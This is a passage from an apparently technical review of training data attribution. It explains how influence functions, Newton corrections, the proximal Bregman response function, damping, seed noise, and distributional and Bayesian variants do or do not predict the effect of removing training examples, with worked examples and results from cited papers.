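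Their guarantee assumes that the gradients and curvatures of different examples barely overlap, as is typical of random vectors in many dimensions. This assumption fails for duplicates, which overlap completely. When two copies are removed together, the leverage correction for each accounts for the curvature lost by removing that copy, but not for the curvature lost by removing the other.

Removing a random tenth of the data lowers the curvature by about a tenth in every direction, and corrections for single examples miss most of this change. In their second paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the rescaled sum by $N/(N-k)$. In tests on 65,536 synthetic examples and on movie reviews, this doubly rescaled version was far more accurate than the single rescaling for random removals, especially when many examples were removed. In the four-number example it overshoots, giving −3.33,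 because the leverage correction has already made part of the same adjustment. The overshoot is a factor of $N/(N-1)$, which is negligible for thousands of examples.

### Searching for the most influential subset

Sometimes the task is to find the $k$ examples whose joint removal would change the result most. Economists have used influence functions to find such groups and check whether the conclusions of large empirical studies depend on a small part of the data. Trying every group is infeasible, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 examples from 1,000. If the effects of removing examples were additive, we could sort the examples by influence and take the top $k$.

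This shortcut can miss the right group even when the effect of removing each example is exact. Suppose the model with the two copies has two additional rare features, each with the same penalty and present in only one example, whose observed value is 0.3. The measured quantity is the sum of the three coefficients. Removing either of these examples lowers the sum by 0.27, and removing one copy lowers it by 0.04. Sorting by individual effect therefore selects the two examples with the additional features. Removing both lowers the sum by 0.55, but removing the two copies would lower it by 0.95.

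One possible fix is to remove the top-ranked example, refit the model and rank the rest again. If one of the copies were removed, the other's effect would rise from 0.04 to 0.91 and it would rank first. In this case neither copy ever ranks first, so neither is removed and this fix fails too.

Yuzheng Hu and colleagues studied this search in *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024). Rubinstein and Hopkins list it among several works that add up Newton estimates for single examples, as a compromise between the speed of influence and the accuracy of a full Newton step. These estimates correct the size of each example's effect, but adding them up still fails in the same way on the two copies.

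### Interaction-aware influence functions

A prediction about a group involves two approximations. One estimates how far the parameters move, and the other estimates how the measured quantity responds to that move. The Newton step improves the first. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, improve the second. They keep the ordinary influence estimate of the parameter shift but add the curvature of the measured quantity. Write $u_i = H^{-1}g_i$, let $u_S$ be the sum of these vectors over the group, and let $H_f$ be the Hessian of $f$. The predicted change from removing the group is

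$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S.$$

The first term is the usual sum. The second expands into one term $u_i^\top H_f u_j$ for every pair of members. When $H_f$ has no negative curvature, a positive term means that two examples move the parameters in similar directions, as measured by $H_f$, and a negative term means that they move them in opposing directions. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that the term is positive for similar examples with the same label and negative for similar examples with different labels. If $f$ is a loss, adding two similar examples with the same label therefore helps less than the sum of their separate effects, and adding two with different labels helps more than that sum.

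In the four-number example, suppose the query is a new number, 4, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-4)^2$. The mean is already 4, so the gradient of this loss is zero and the usual sum predicts no change from removing the 3 and the 10. The interaction term predicts a rise of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.25)^2$, or 0.78, but the actual rise is 3.13. The remaining error comes entirely from the parameter shift, which the method still estimates as −1.25. If the measured quantity were the mean itself, its curvature would be zero and the interaction term would vanish. The method also underestimates the effect of removing the two copies. It predicts that the loss on a third copy would rise by 0.003, but the actual rise is 0.499.

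Heo and colleagues tested the method on groups of similar examples, which they expected to be difficult. They cited *Most Influential Subset Selection* for evidence that existing estimates fail on such groups. Each group contained a random training example and the 399 others whose model outputs were closest to its own (99 for one small dataset). For each of six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, they formed 50 groups, retrained without each one, and measured the average loss on held-out data.

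The rank correlation between ordinary influence estimates and retraining results ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero in the harder cases. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. Measuring held-out loss probably favoured this method, because a well-trained model is often close to a minimum of that loss, where the slope is small and the curvature matters more. An older correction by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues, which expands the parameter shift to second order, was unstable on the same groups. Combining it with the interaction term either changed the results little or made them clearly worse.

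Heo and colleagues also used the formula to choose data. When examples are added, the first term changes sign and the second does not, so the formula penalizes each new candidate for resembling those already chosen. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta.

| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) |
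|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest summed influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Interaction-aware | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Choosing examples by summed influence did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tasks. A possible reason comes from a smaller experiment on images, where the top-ranked examples came from only a few classes when the selection budget was small. Accounting for interactions between examples took little extra compute. Both influence methods took about 31 GPU-hours, and the interaction-aware selection added about 50 seconds per task. On GSM8K, however, it did worse than two methods that select text similar to the task, which scored about 58.

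### When the sum is good enough

Adding up influences works best when the group is a small, random part of the data and the examples far outnumber the parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, where removing $k$ random examples out of $N$ shifts the $p$ parameters by order $\sqrt{kp}/N$. Dividing their error estimate by this shift gives a relative error of order $(k+p)/N$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the fraction of the data removed plus the average leverage. Their proof requires $k$ and $p$ to be well below $\sqrt{N}$. For neural networks, even methods that compute the derivative much more accurately, such as MAGIC, predict less well as more data is dropped.

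Additive predictions can work for much larger removals if they are fitted to retrained models. The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues worked for random halves of an image dataset. In a random half, an example's duplicate is present about half the time, so the fitted weight averages over cases with and without the duplicate. An influence score describes only the full dataset, with every duplicate present. Tests on random subsets, including the LDS, can therefore make an additive method look more reliable than it would be for removing a whole website or every copy of a text.

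Removing the top-ranked examples can work poorly for reasons other than interactions between examples. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who used influence scores to find the sources of toxic output in a language model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Matlin and colleagues attribute these results to scoring whole documents, which mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens and penalised the toxic ones during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

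## What the formula predicts for a neural network

The influence formula assumes that training reaches a unique minimum with positive curvature, which rarely happens with neural networks. We can still put a network's gradients and curvature into the formula, but it isn't obvious what the result predicts.

### Where the assumptions fail

Suppose a linear model outputs $a x_1 + b x_2$, and both inputs are 1 in every training example. If the target values have a mean of 4, the squared error is lowest everywhere on the line $a + b = 4$. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount at each step, so it goes from (0, 0) to (2, 2), but from (3, 0) to (3.5, 0.5). Networks with more parameters than training examples typically have many minima too. *TLXML* (2025), which applies influence functions to models that learn from many tasks, notes that the final position along the flat directions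 depends on the starting point and the learning algorithm. Retraining without an example from a new starting point can therefore end far from the original parameters, even if removing the example made no difference.

With the usual halved squared error, the Hessian of the average loss in this model is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its curvature is 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so it has no inverse.

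Stopping training early causes a different problem. Suppose another model outputs the product of its two parameters, $ab$, and its only training example has the target 1. Training stops at $a = b = 0.5$, where the output is 0.25. Increasing either parameter would lower the loss, so more weight on the example should increase both. But the formula divides by the curvature, which is −0.25 along (1, 1) at this point, so the predicted shift has the wrong sign. The formula gives a shift of −1.5 in each parameter per unit of $\epsilon$, which moves the output away from its target. Adding a damping of 0.1 changes the curvature to −0.15 and makes the error larger.

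The Gauss-Newton Hessian avoids negative curvature by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and let $H_{y,i}$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^\top H_{y,i} J_i.$$

If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, $G$ has no negative curvature, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. In the multiplying model, $G$ has curvature 0.5 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). With a damping of 0.1, the formula now predicts a shift of +0.625 in each parameter, which is in the right direction.

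### Tests that found influence functions fragile

Koh and Liang had shown that the formula's predictions agreed well with retraining for one small convolutional network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held for other networks. For each test point, they computed the influence of the training examples, usually picked the most influential ones, and retrained without each of them in turn, starting from the trained parameters and running for a small fraction of the original steps.

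The first test used a network small enough for an exact Hessian, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay (L2 regularisation), the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed a damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network's width increased from 8 units to 50, and it fell as depth increased. The solver was not the main cause of these drops, because the Hessian was inverted exactly.

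For larger image networks, the 40 most influential training images were removed one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
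| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The deepest network had the lowest correlations on both datasets when trained with weight decay. Weight decay raised the correlation for every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 two of the four networks had higher correlations without it. The correlation also depended on the test image, and was only 0.09 for ResNet-50 on a CIFAR-10 image of median loss.

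In the small CNN, the predictions were good for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of influence. Images near that percentile have similar influence scores, so small errors can easily change their order.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues took two test images and, for each, retrained a ResNet-50 without the 50 most influential training images, removing one at a time. The correlations were below 0.15 for both. When they continued training for the same two epochs (passes through the data) with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. The model had not converged, so the extra training could easily hide the effect of one missing image. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the influence estimates were wrong.

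Basu and colleagues suggested several causes, including large curvature and differences in loss landscape between architectures, but said the precise reasons were hard to establish. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and also called the reason for the fragility unclear.

### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues broke the mismatch down by moving from full retraining to the influence formula in small steps. They trained a network on all the data and picked 20 random training examples. For each one, they produced six versions of the model without it:

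1. They retrained from the original random starting point for one and a half times the original number of epochs, reusing the original order of the data for as long as the first run had lasted.
2. They retrained from the already trained parameters for half the original number of epochs.
3. They repeated this with a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
4. They kept the penalty but replaced the training loss with a term that penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data.
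5. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the trained parameters, and the loss with a quadratic one.
6. They computed the influence formula with LiSSA, an iterative solver.

Each version differs from the one before it in one respect, so the distance between the two versions' outputs on the training data measures the effect of that change. Bae and colleagues call the five differences, in order, the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, the linearisation error and the solver error.

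The warm-start gap occurs because the loss has many minima, and a run that starts at the trained parameters tends to reach one near them. Damping causes the proximity gap, because adding $\lambda$ to the curvature has the same effect as the penalty on moving the parameters. The non-convergence gap appears when ordinary retraining keeps improving a model that had not finished training, as happened on ImageNet.

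The table shows some of the distances. Their scale depends on the model, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
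| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

Most of the mismatch comes from the warm start, the proximity penalty and non-convergence. Linearisation and solver errors are tiny in the image models but larger in the transformer, the only language model tested, where the linearisation error is about a sixth of the proximity gap.

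Basu and colleagues reported that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results, but the two ended far apart in many of the networks Bae and colleagues later tested. The two groups also disagree about depth. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the gaps. Both groups found that stronger weight decay helps, probably because it makes the loss more nearly convex.

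### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues concluded that the influence formula is accurate for a different counterfactual, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes a finished model that adjusts to a new weight on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters when training stopped, whether or not it had converged, and let $h(\theta, x_i)$ be the network's output on example $i$. In the notation of Grosse and colleagues, the PBRF is

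$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to their old values. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output lies above the tangent drawn at the old output. Write $L_i(y)$ for the loss on example $i$ when the network's output is $y$. Then

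$$D_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s).$$

For halved squared error, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-y^s)^2$, which no longer contains the true target. For cross-entropy, minimising the divergence is equivalent to training on the model's predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. The old parameters already minimise the divergence, so further training on it cannot improve the model's fit to the data.

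The second term, $\epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)$, changes example $m$'s weight, as in the ordinary response function. The third term keeps the parameters near $\theta^s$, including in directions that don't affect any training prediction. This makes the minimum well defined for small $\epsilon$ even when the ordinary training loss has many minima.

The derivative of the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$ follows in three steps.

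1. At $\epsilon = 0$, the divergence and the distance penalty are both zero at $\theta^s$ and cannot be negative. The gradient of the objective there is therefore zero, even if training stopped early.
2. The curvature of a network's loss has one part from the way the loss curves with the outputs, and another from the way the outputs curve with the parameters. The second part is multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the Bregman divergence that slope is zero at the old outputs, so only the first part remains, which is $G$. The distance penalty adds $\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.
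3. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives $(G + \lambda I)\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell_m(\theta^s) = 0$, and therefore

$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_m(\theta^s).$$

In the multiplying model that stopped at an output of 0.25, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 0.25)^2$. Its gradient is zero at $a = b = 0.5$, and its Hessian there equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which is therefore exact for this objective. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, explain that the inverse of $G$ gives little weight to directions in which a small step would strongly alter the model's other predictions. An example therefore scores highly if more weight on it would change the measured quantity without changing those other predictions much.

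Bae and colleagues compared the formula's predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes, using five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The rank correlations were between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining from scratch, and between −0.51 and 0.58 for retraining from the trained parameters. For the PBRF, the rank correlations were between 0.52 and 0.99, and the Pearson correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. These values are uncertain because each network had only 20 removals, but the difference between the PBRF and retraining is large.

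In another experiment, they continued training each model twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the two results. This cancels much of the improvement that comes from training for longer. For networks with two hidden layers on four datasets, the Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and this difference was 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they used the second run alone. Some of the apparent failure of influence functions therefore came from the retraining used to judge them.

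### What damping does

Damping can look like a numerical convenience, but it often determines the size of the answer. Along each direction $k$ in which the curvature is $\sigma_k$, let $q_k$ and $r_k$ be the components of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. The influence is then

$$\mathcal{I}_f(m) = -\sum_k \frac{q_k\,r_k}{\sigma_k+\lambda}.$$

Damping barely matters where the curvature is much larger than $\lambda$. Where the curvature is much smaller, the contribution is close to $-q_k r_k/\lambda$ and depends almost entirely on the chosen damping.

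The linear model above has curvature 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). If the query and the training example have the same gradient $g$, the influence without its minus sign is $g^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$, which works out as follows.

| Gradient $g$ | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| (1, −1) | 20 | 200 |

Reducing the damping tenfold changes the formula's result by less than 5% in the steep direction but multiplies it by ten in the flat direction.

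In this model, only a new example can have a gradient of (1, −1), because every existing one has inputs (1, 1). Similarly, in networks trained with squared error or cross-entropy, the gradient of an example already counted in $G$ has no component along the exactly flat directions of $G$. But $G$ can still have many nearly flat directions. If the curvature along (1, −1) were 0.001 instead of 0, the products would be about 19.8 and 182, so the answer would still depend heavily on the damping.

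Suppose the model has 100 training examples, and we add one with inputs (1, −1) for which the model's output is too high by 1. The loss on this example is 0.5 before any adjustment. The table shows how much that loss would fall.

| Method | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence formula | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| PBRF | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Retraining until convergence | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving along (1, −1) does not increase the loss on the existing data, so full retraining fits the new example perfectly, however small its weight. With the smaller damping, the formula predicts that a loss of only 0.5 will fall by 2.00. The PBRF also depends on $\lambda$ but cannot overshoot in this way, because it uses the loss itself instead of its initial slope.

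Bae and colleagues compare $\lambda$ to stopping training early. A few steps of gradient descent make much of the possible progress in steep directions but little in flat ones, so a larger $\lambda$ corresponds roughly to adjusting the finished model for fewer steps. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), $\lambda$ sets how tightly a probability distribution over nearby parameters clusters around the trained ones. The paper uses this distribution in place of the single trained model, and its influence measure is, to leading order, the damped formula.

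*TLXML* instead ignores the flat directions by using a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the curvature only where it isn't zero. In the example above, this gives 1 for the gradient (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), for which damping gave 20 or 200. The user doesn't have to choose $\lambda$, but still has to decide which small curvatures count as zero.

Discarding nearly flat directions may also remove useful information. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) separated the influence calculation into directions of different curvature and found that those with low curvature were essential for good estimates. Very large damping has a similar drawback. Dixon and colleagues note that it removes the curvature correction, leaving the same ranking as a plain gradient dot product.

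Researchers therefore have to find a middle value of $\lambda$. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), the linear datamodeling score often rose to a single peak and then fell as $\lambda$ increased. The $\lambda$ that best predicts retraining may differ from the one at which the formula best matches its own PBRF. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

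### Whether the local counterfactual is the right one

The PBRF explains much of the formula's disagreement with retraining. The formula's close match with the PBRF is partly expected, because the formula is the derivative of the PBRF and the two must agree for a small enough change in weight. The experiments show that removing one example is usually a small enough change, and that the solver works well. When Bae and colleagues removed larger parts of the data, the linearisation error rose sharply.

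The comparison can reasonably exclude non-convergence, because people asking about an example don't want to measure the effect of training for longer. Excluding the effect of the warm start is harder to justify. If someone asks whether a model would have acquired a behaviour without seeing certain documents, they are asking about a model trained without them from the start. The PBRF starts from the finished model and penalises changes to everything else it has learned, including anything it learned only because of those documents. Retraining from scratch is a difficult standard for single examples, though, because random variation between runs can be larger than the example's effect.

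Grosse and colleagues accept the PBRF as the target for their work on language models, but expect it to miss important changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of a model's internal representations. Suppose a group of documents helped a network form a circuit early on, and later training relied on that circuit. A small adjustment to the finished network could leave the circuit almost intact, while a network trained without those documents might never have formed it. Grosse and colleagues test how closely their estimates match the PBRF, but not how well the PBRF describes training.

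Some uses of influence estimates don't require predicting the result of training from scratch. Bae and colleagues assigned random labels to a tenth of the images in a small MNIST training set, then ranked all the images by self-influence, computed with the PBRF. The top 20% of this ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions worked similarly well. Such a ranking is useful for cleaning a dataset because a person can check each label directly. A developer deciding whether to exclude a source from the next training run has no such check, and needs to know how the retrained model would behave.

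## Random training runs and the choice of counterfactual

Training a network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed determines both. "The model without this example" can therefore mean several things. The losses below are invented and cover four seeds, each used to train one model with the example and one without it.

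| Seed | Loss with the example | Loss without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.03 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 1.98 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 2.06 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 2.01 | −0.02 |
| Average | 2.01 | 2.02 | +0.01 |

If the model came from seed 2, repeating its run exactly without the example lowers the loss by 0.04. Over new runs, removing the example raises the loss by 0.01 on average. It also widens the range of losses from 0.04 to 0.08, which cannot be inferred from either number.

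The useful answer depends on who is asking. Someone investigating a strange reply from a released model wants to know about that model, so the natural comparison is an exact repeat of its training run. A developer choosing data for the next model cares about the average across runs, and perhaps the spread, because nobody knows yet how the next run will turn out.

### Seed noise in the prediction error

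Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of a prediction into two parts. Let $f(w)$ be the measured quantity after training with data weights $w$, which now varies with the seed, and let $\hat f(w)$ be the prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)],$$

where the averages run over seeds. The first part is reducible, and it vanishes when the method predicts the average outcome. The second part is seed noise, which no attribution method can predict from the data alone. In the table, a method that correctly predicts an average loss of 2.02 without the example still misses individual runs by about 0.03.

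Fixing the seed removes the second part, because the result then depends only on the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom call this setting single-model data attribution and designed their method, MAGIC, for it. They point out that a perfect single-model method also solves the average problem, since you can average its predictions over many seeds. The reverse doesn't hold, because you can't work out the −0.04 change for seed 2 from the average change of +0.01.

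Because of seed noise, measuring the average effect of one example can take many training runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing an example raises the loss by 0.001, and that the loss varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. With $n$ runs in each arm (with the example and without it), the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $0.01\sqrt{2/n}$. Reducing this to 0.0005, half the size of the effect, takes 800 runs per arm. Using the same seeds in both arms reduces the number of runs needed if the losses of paired runs stay correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs are enough.

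Noise of this size can also make a good method look useless. Suppose the true effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.001, and a researcher checks each prediction with a single retrained model. Even perfect predictions of the average effects would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the measurements. Averaging 100 runs per example would raise the correlation to about 0.7. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that such noise explains the poor results of influence functions in leave-one-out tests. They consider these tests noisy but still valid, and show in a small experiment that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of leave-one-out outcomes well.

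### One passage in 32 pretraining runs

A fixed seed makes the counterfactual exact, but the two runs may still diverge for reasons that have little to do with what the example contained. To measure this, Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 copies of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four conditions per seed. In three of the conditions, they replaced one row of a 256-row batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak. The new row contained a 194-token passage of either fluent prose about a real musician, fluent prose about an invented person, or random characters. In the fourth condition, they changed nothing. For each seed, all four runs were bit-for-bit identical until step 200.

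To test whether the models had learned the passages, Speck and Shepard compared the two fluent conditions. Those two runs differed only in the 194 tokens, whereas an injected run and its twin differed in a row of 1,024. Fifty steps after the injection, models trained on a passage had a lower loss on it than models trained on the other one, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. (A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is computed with natural logarithms.) The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds.

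By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either effect. This is reasonable evidence that the effect of the passage about the invented person had mostly faded, because the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025. For the other passage, an effect had to be 0.079 to have the same chance of being detected, so one as large as the original 0.044 could have been missed. These comparisons were also exploratory, unlike the main test, which they had registered in advance.

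Fifty steps after the injection, the parameters of the injected runs had barely moved away from those of their twins, but by the end the distance between them was 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. It was almost the same for prose and random characters. Much of this distance made little difference to what the models did. Speck and Shepard evaluated models along the straight line between the final parameters of two runs and measured how far the loss rose above the level expected from the two ends. The loss rose by 0.15 nats between an injected run and its twin, compared with 4.9 nats between runs with different seeds.

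This drift can contaminate the single-run comparison. At the end of training, one group of injected models differed from its twins by 0.052 nats on a passage it had never seen, with the same sign for all eight seeds. A researcher who tested only that passage and compared only against the twins could have mistaken general drift for an effect of the passage's content. Drift may also have lowered the correlations that Bae and colleagues found when they retrained networks from scratch, since they too compared single runs.

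Speck and Shepard did not compute influence estimates for their passages, so the experiment doesn't test the formula. It also covers only one model size, one pair of fluent passages and one early point in training. The effect of a passage seen near the end of training, or repeated many times, would have been less likely to fade.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues target the whole distribution of trained models. They define an example's distributional influence as any chosen measure of the difference between the outcomes with and without that example. They give three measures, shown here for the four invented seeds.

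| Measure | Result for the table above |
|---|---|
| Change in the mean | +0.01 |
| Change in the variance | from 0.00025 to 0.00085 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.017 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single number such as a loss, one sorts the values from each distribution, pairs them in order, and takes the root mean square of the differences. The distance responds to changes in both the mean and the spread.

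These measures can rank examples differently. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions of different runs diverge sharply. The second point ranked first by Wasserstein distance. They also used influence functions to choose examples whose removal would reduce the variance between runs of a small network trained on handwritten digits, and retraining confirmed the prediction. A developer could use this method to make training more repeatable. The linear datamodeling score can't evaluate such predictions, because in this framework it only tests the ranking of mean effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the score for other measures.

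They predict the distribution in three steps:

1. Train several models on the full data with different seeds.
2. Shift each model's parameters by its own estimated response to removing the example. With the influence formula, this shift is $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_m$, computed at that model's parameters.
3. Compare the measured quantity across the shifted and the original models.

Influence functions therefore need several trained models here, but no new training for each example.

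The formula's usual derivation assumes a unique optimum, so the formula may not give the right shift when there isn't one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify it by following a small weight change through training. Whenever the example appears in a batch, its altered weight pushes the parameters along its gradient. Each update also shrinks the accumulated effect in directions where the loss is curved. Late in training, the push and the shrinkage balance, and the effect then satisfies the same equation as the influence formula. They prove that, under certain conditions, the effect converges to the influence estimate at whichever local minimum the run approaches, plus a component along exactly flat directions. That component depends on the run's history, because no curvature shrinks it. If the run approaches a saddle point instead of a minimum, they expect the effect to grow without limit.

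The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, but real networks rarely meet all of its conditions. The learning rate has to decay in a particular way, and training has to continue to its limit. The example's gradient can't have a component along the flat directions, and nonzero curvatures have to be bounded away from zero. In a test on a small concrete-strength dataset, the correlation between the influence estimates and the effects computed by following the whole run rose to about 0.9 late in training. The correlation was higher with smaller learning rates.

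A second theorem models the trained parameters as random draws concentrated at the global minima of the loss. Among all small shifts of these draws, the influence estimate comes closest to producing the distribution for the changed weights. This result assumes that the example's loss is the same at all the global minima, which rules out cases where reweighting the example changes how often runs end near each one. Suppose half of all runs end near one minimum and half near another, and removing an example changes the shares to 60% and 40%. Shifting each trained model slightly cannot reproduce this change, because some runs would have to move from one minimum to the other.

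### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* also works with a distribution, but of parameters near a single trained model. It estimates influence from how losses vary together across those parameters, so it never has to invert a Hessian. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters. The probability of nearby parameters $\theta$ is

$$p_\gamma(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^N w_k\,\ell_k(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\Big),$$

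so parameters are more likely if they fit the data well and stay close to the trained ones. A larger $\gamma$ keeps them closer. The measured quantity $f$ has an average over this distribution, and influence is the derivative of that average with respect to a data weight $w_i$. Raising $w_i$ makes parameters with a high loss on example $i$ less likely. Differentiating the exponential contributes $-\mathbb{E}[f\,\ell_i]$, and differentiating the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 contributes $+\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$. Together they give

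$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial w_i}\Big|_{w=1} = -\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma\big(\ell_i(\theta),\,f(\theta)\big).$$

Multiplying by $N$ gives the derivative with respect to $\epsilon$. If nearby parameters that do worse on the training example also tend to do worse on the query, the covariance is positive, and more weight on the example should lower the query's loss.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 and $\gamma = 0$, $\theta$ is normally distributed with mean 4 and variance 1/4. The covariance between $\theta$ and the loss on the 10 is $-6 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = -1.5$, so the predicted shift from removing the 10 is −1.5, the same as the ordinary influence estimate. The two methods differ when the measured quantity is a curved function of $\theta$. For the loss on a query of 4, the influence formula predicts no change from removing the 10 and the covariance predicts a rise of 0.03, while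 the loss at the optimum rises by 2. The covariance includes curvature that the influence formula ignores, but it is still a slope at the current example weights.

For a network, the covariance has to be estimated from samples. The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at $\theta^s$ and repeats the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{N\beta}{B}\sum_{k\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ell_k(\theta) + \gamma(\theta-\theta^s)\Big) + \text{noise},$$

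where $\eta$ is the step size and also the variance of the noise, and $B$ is the batch size. The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly the data hold the parameters in place. After each update, the current model computes its loss on every training example and query under study. Several independent runs of the sampler produce a table of losses, and the covariances come directly from it.

The main comparison is with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation to the Gauss-Newton Hessian. On a network with about two million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, the two methods had similar linear datamodeling scores, with the Bayesian method slightly ahead when the set of candidate training images was small and slightly behind when it was large. Both beat the gradient dot product. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network.

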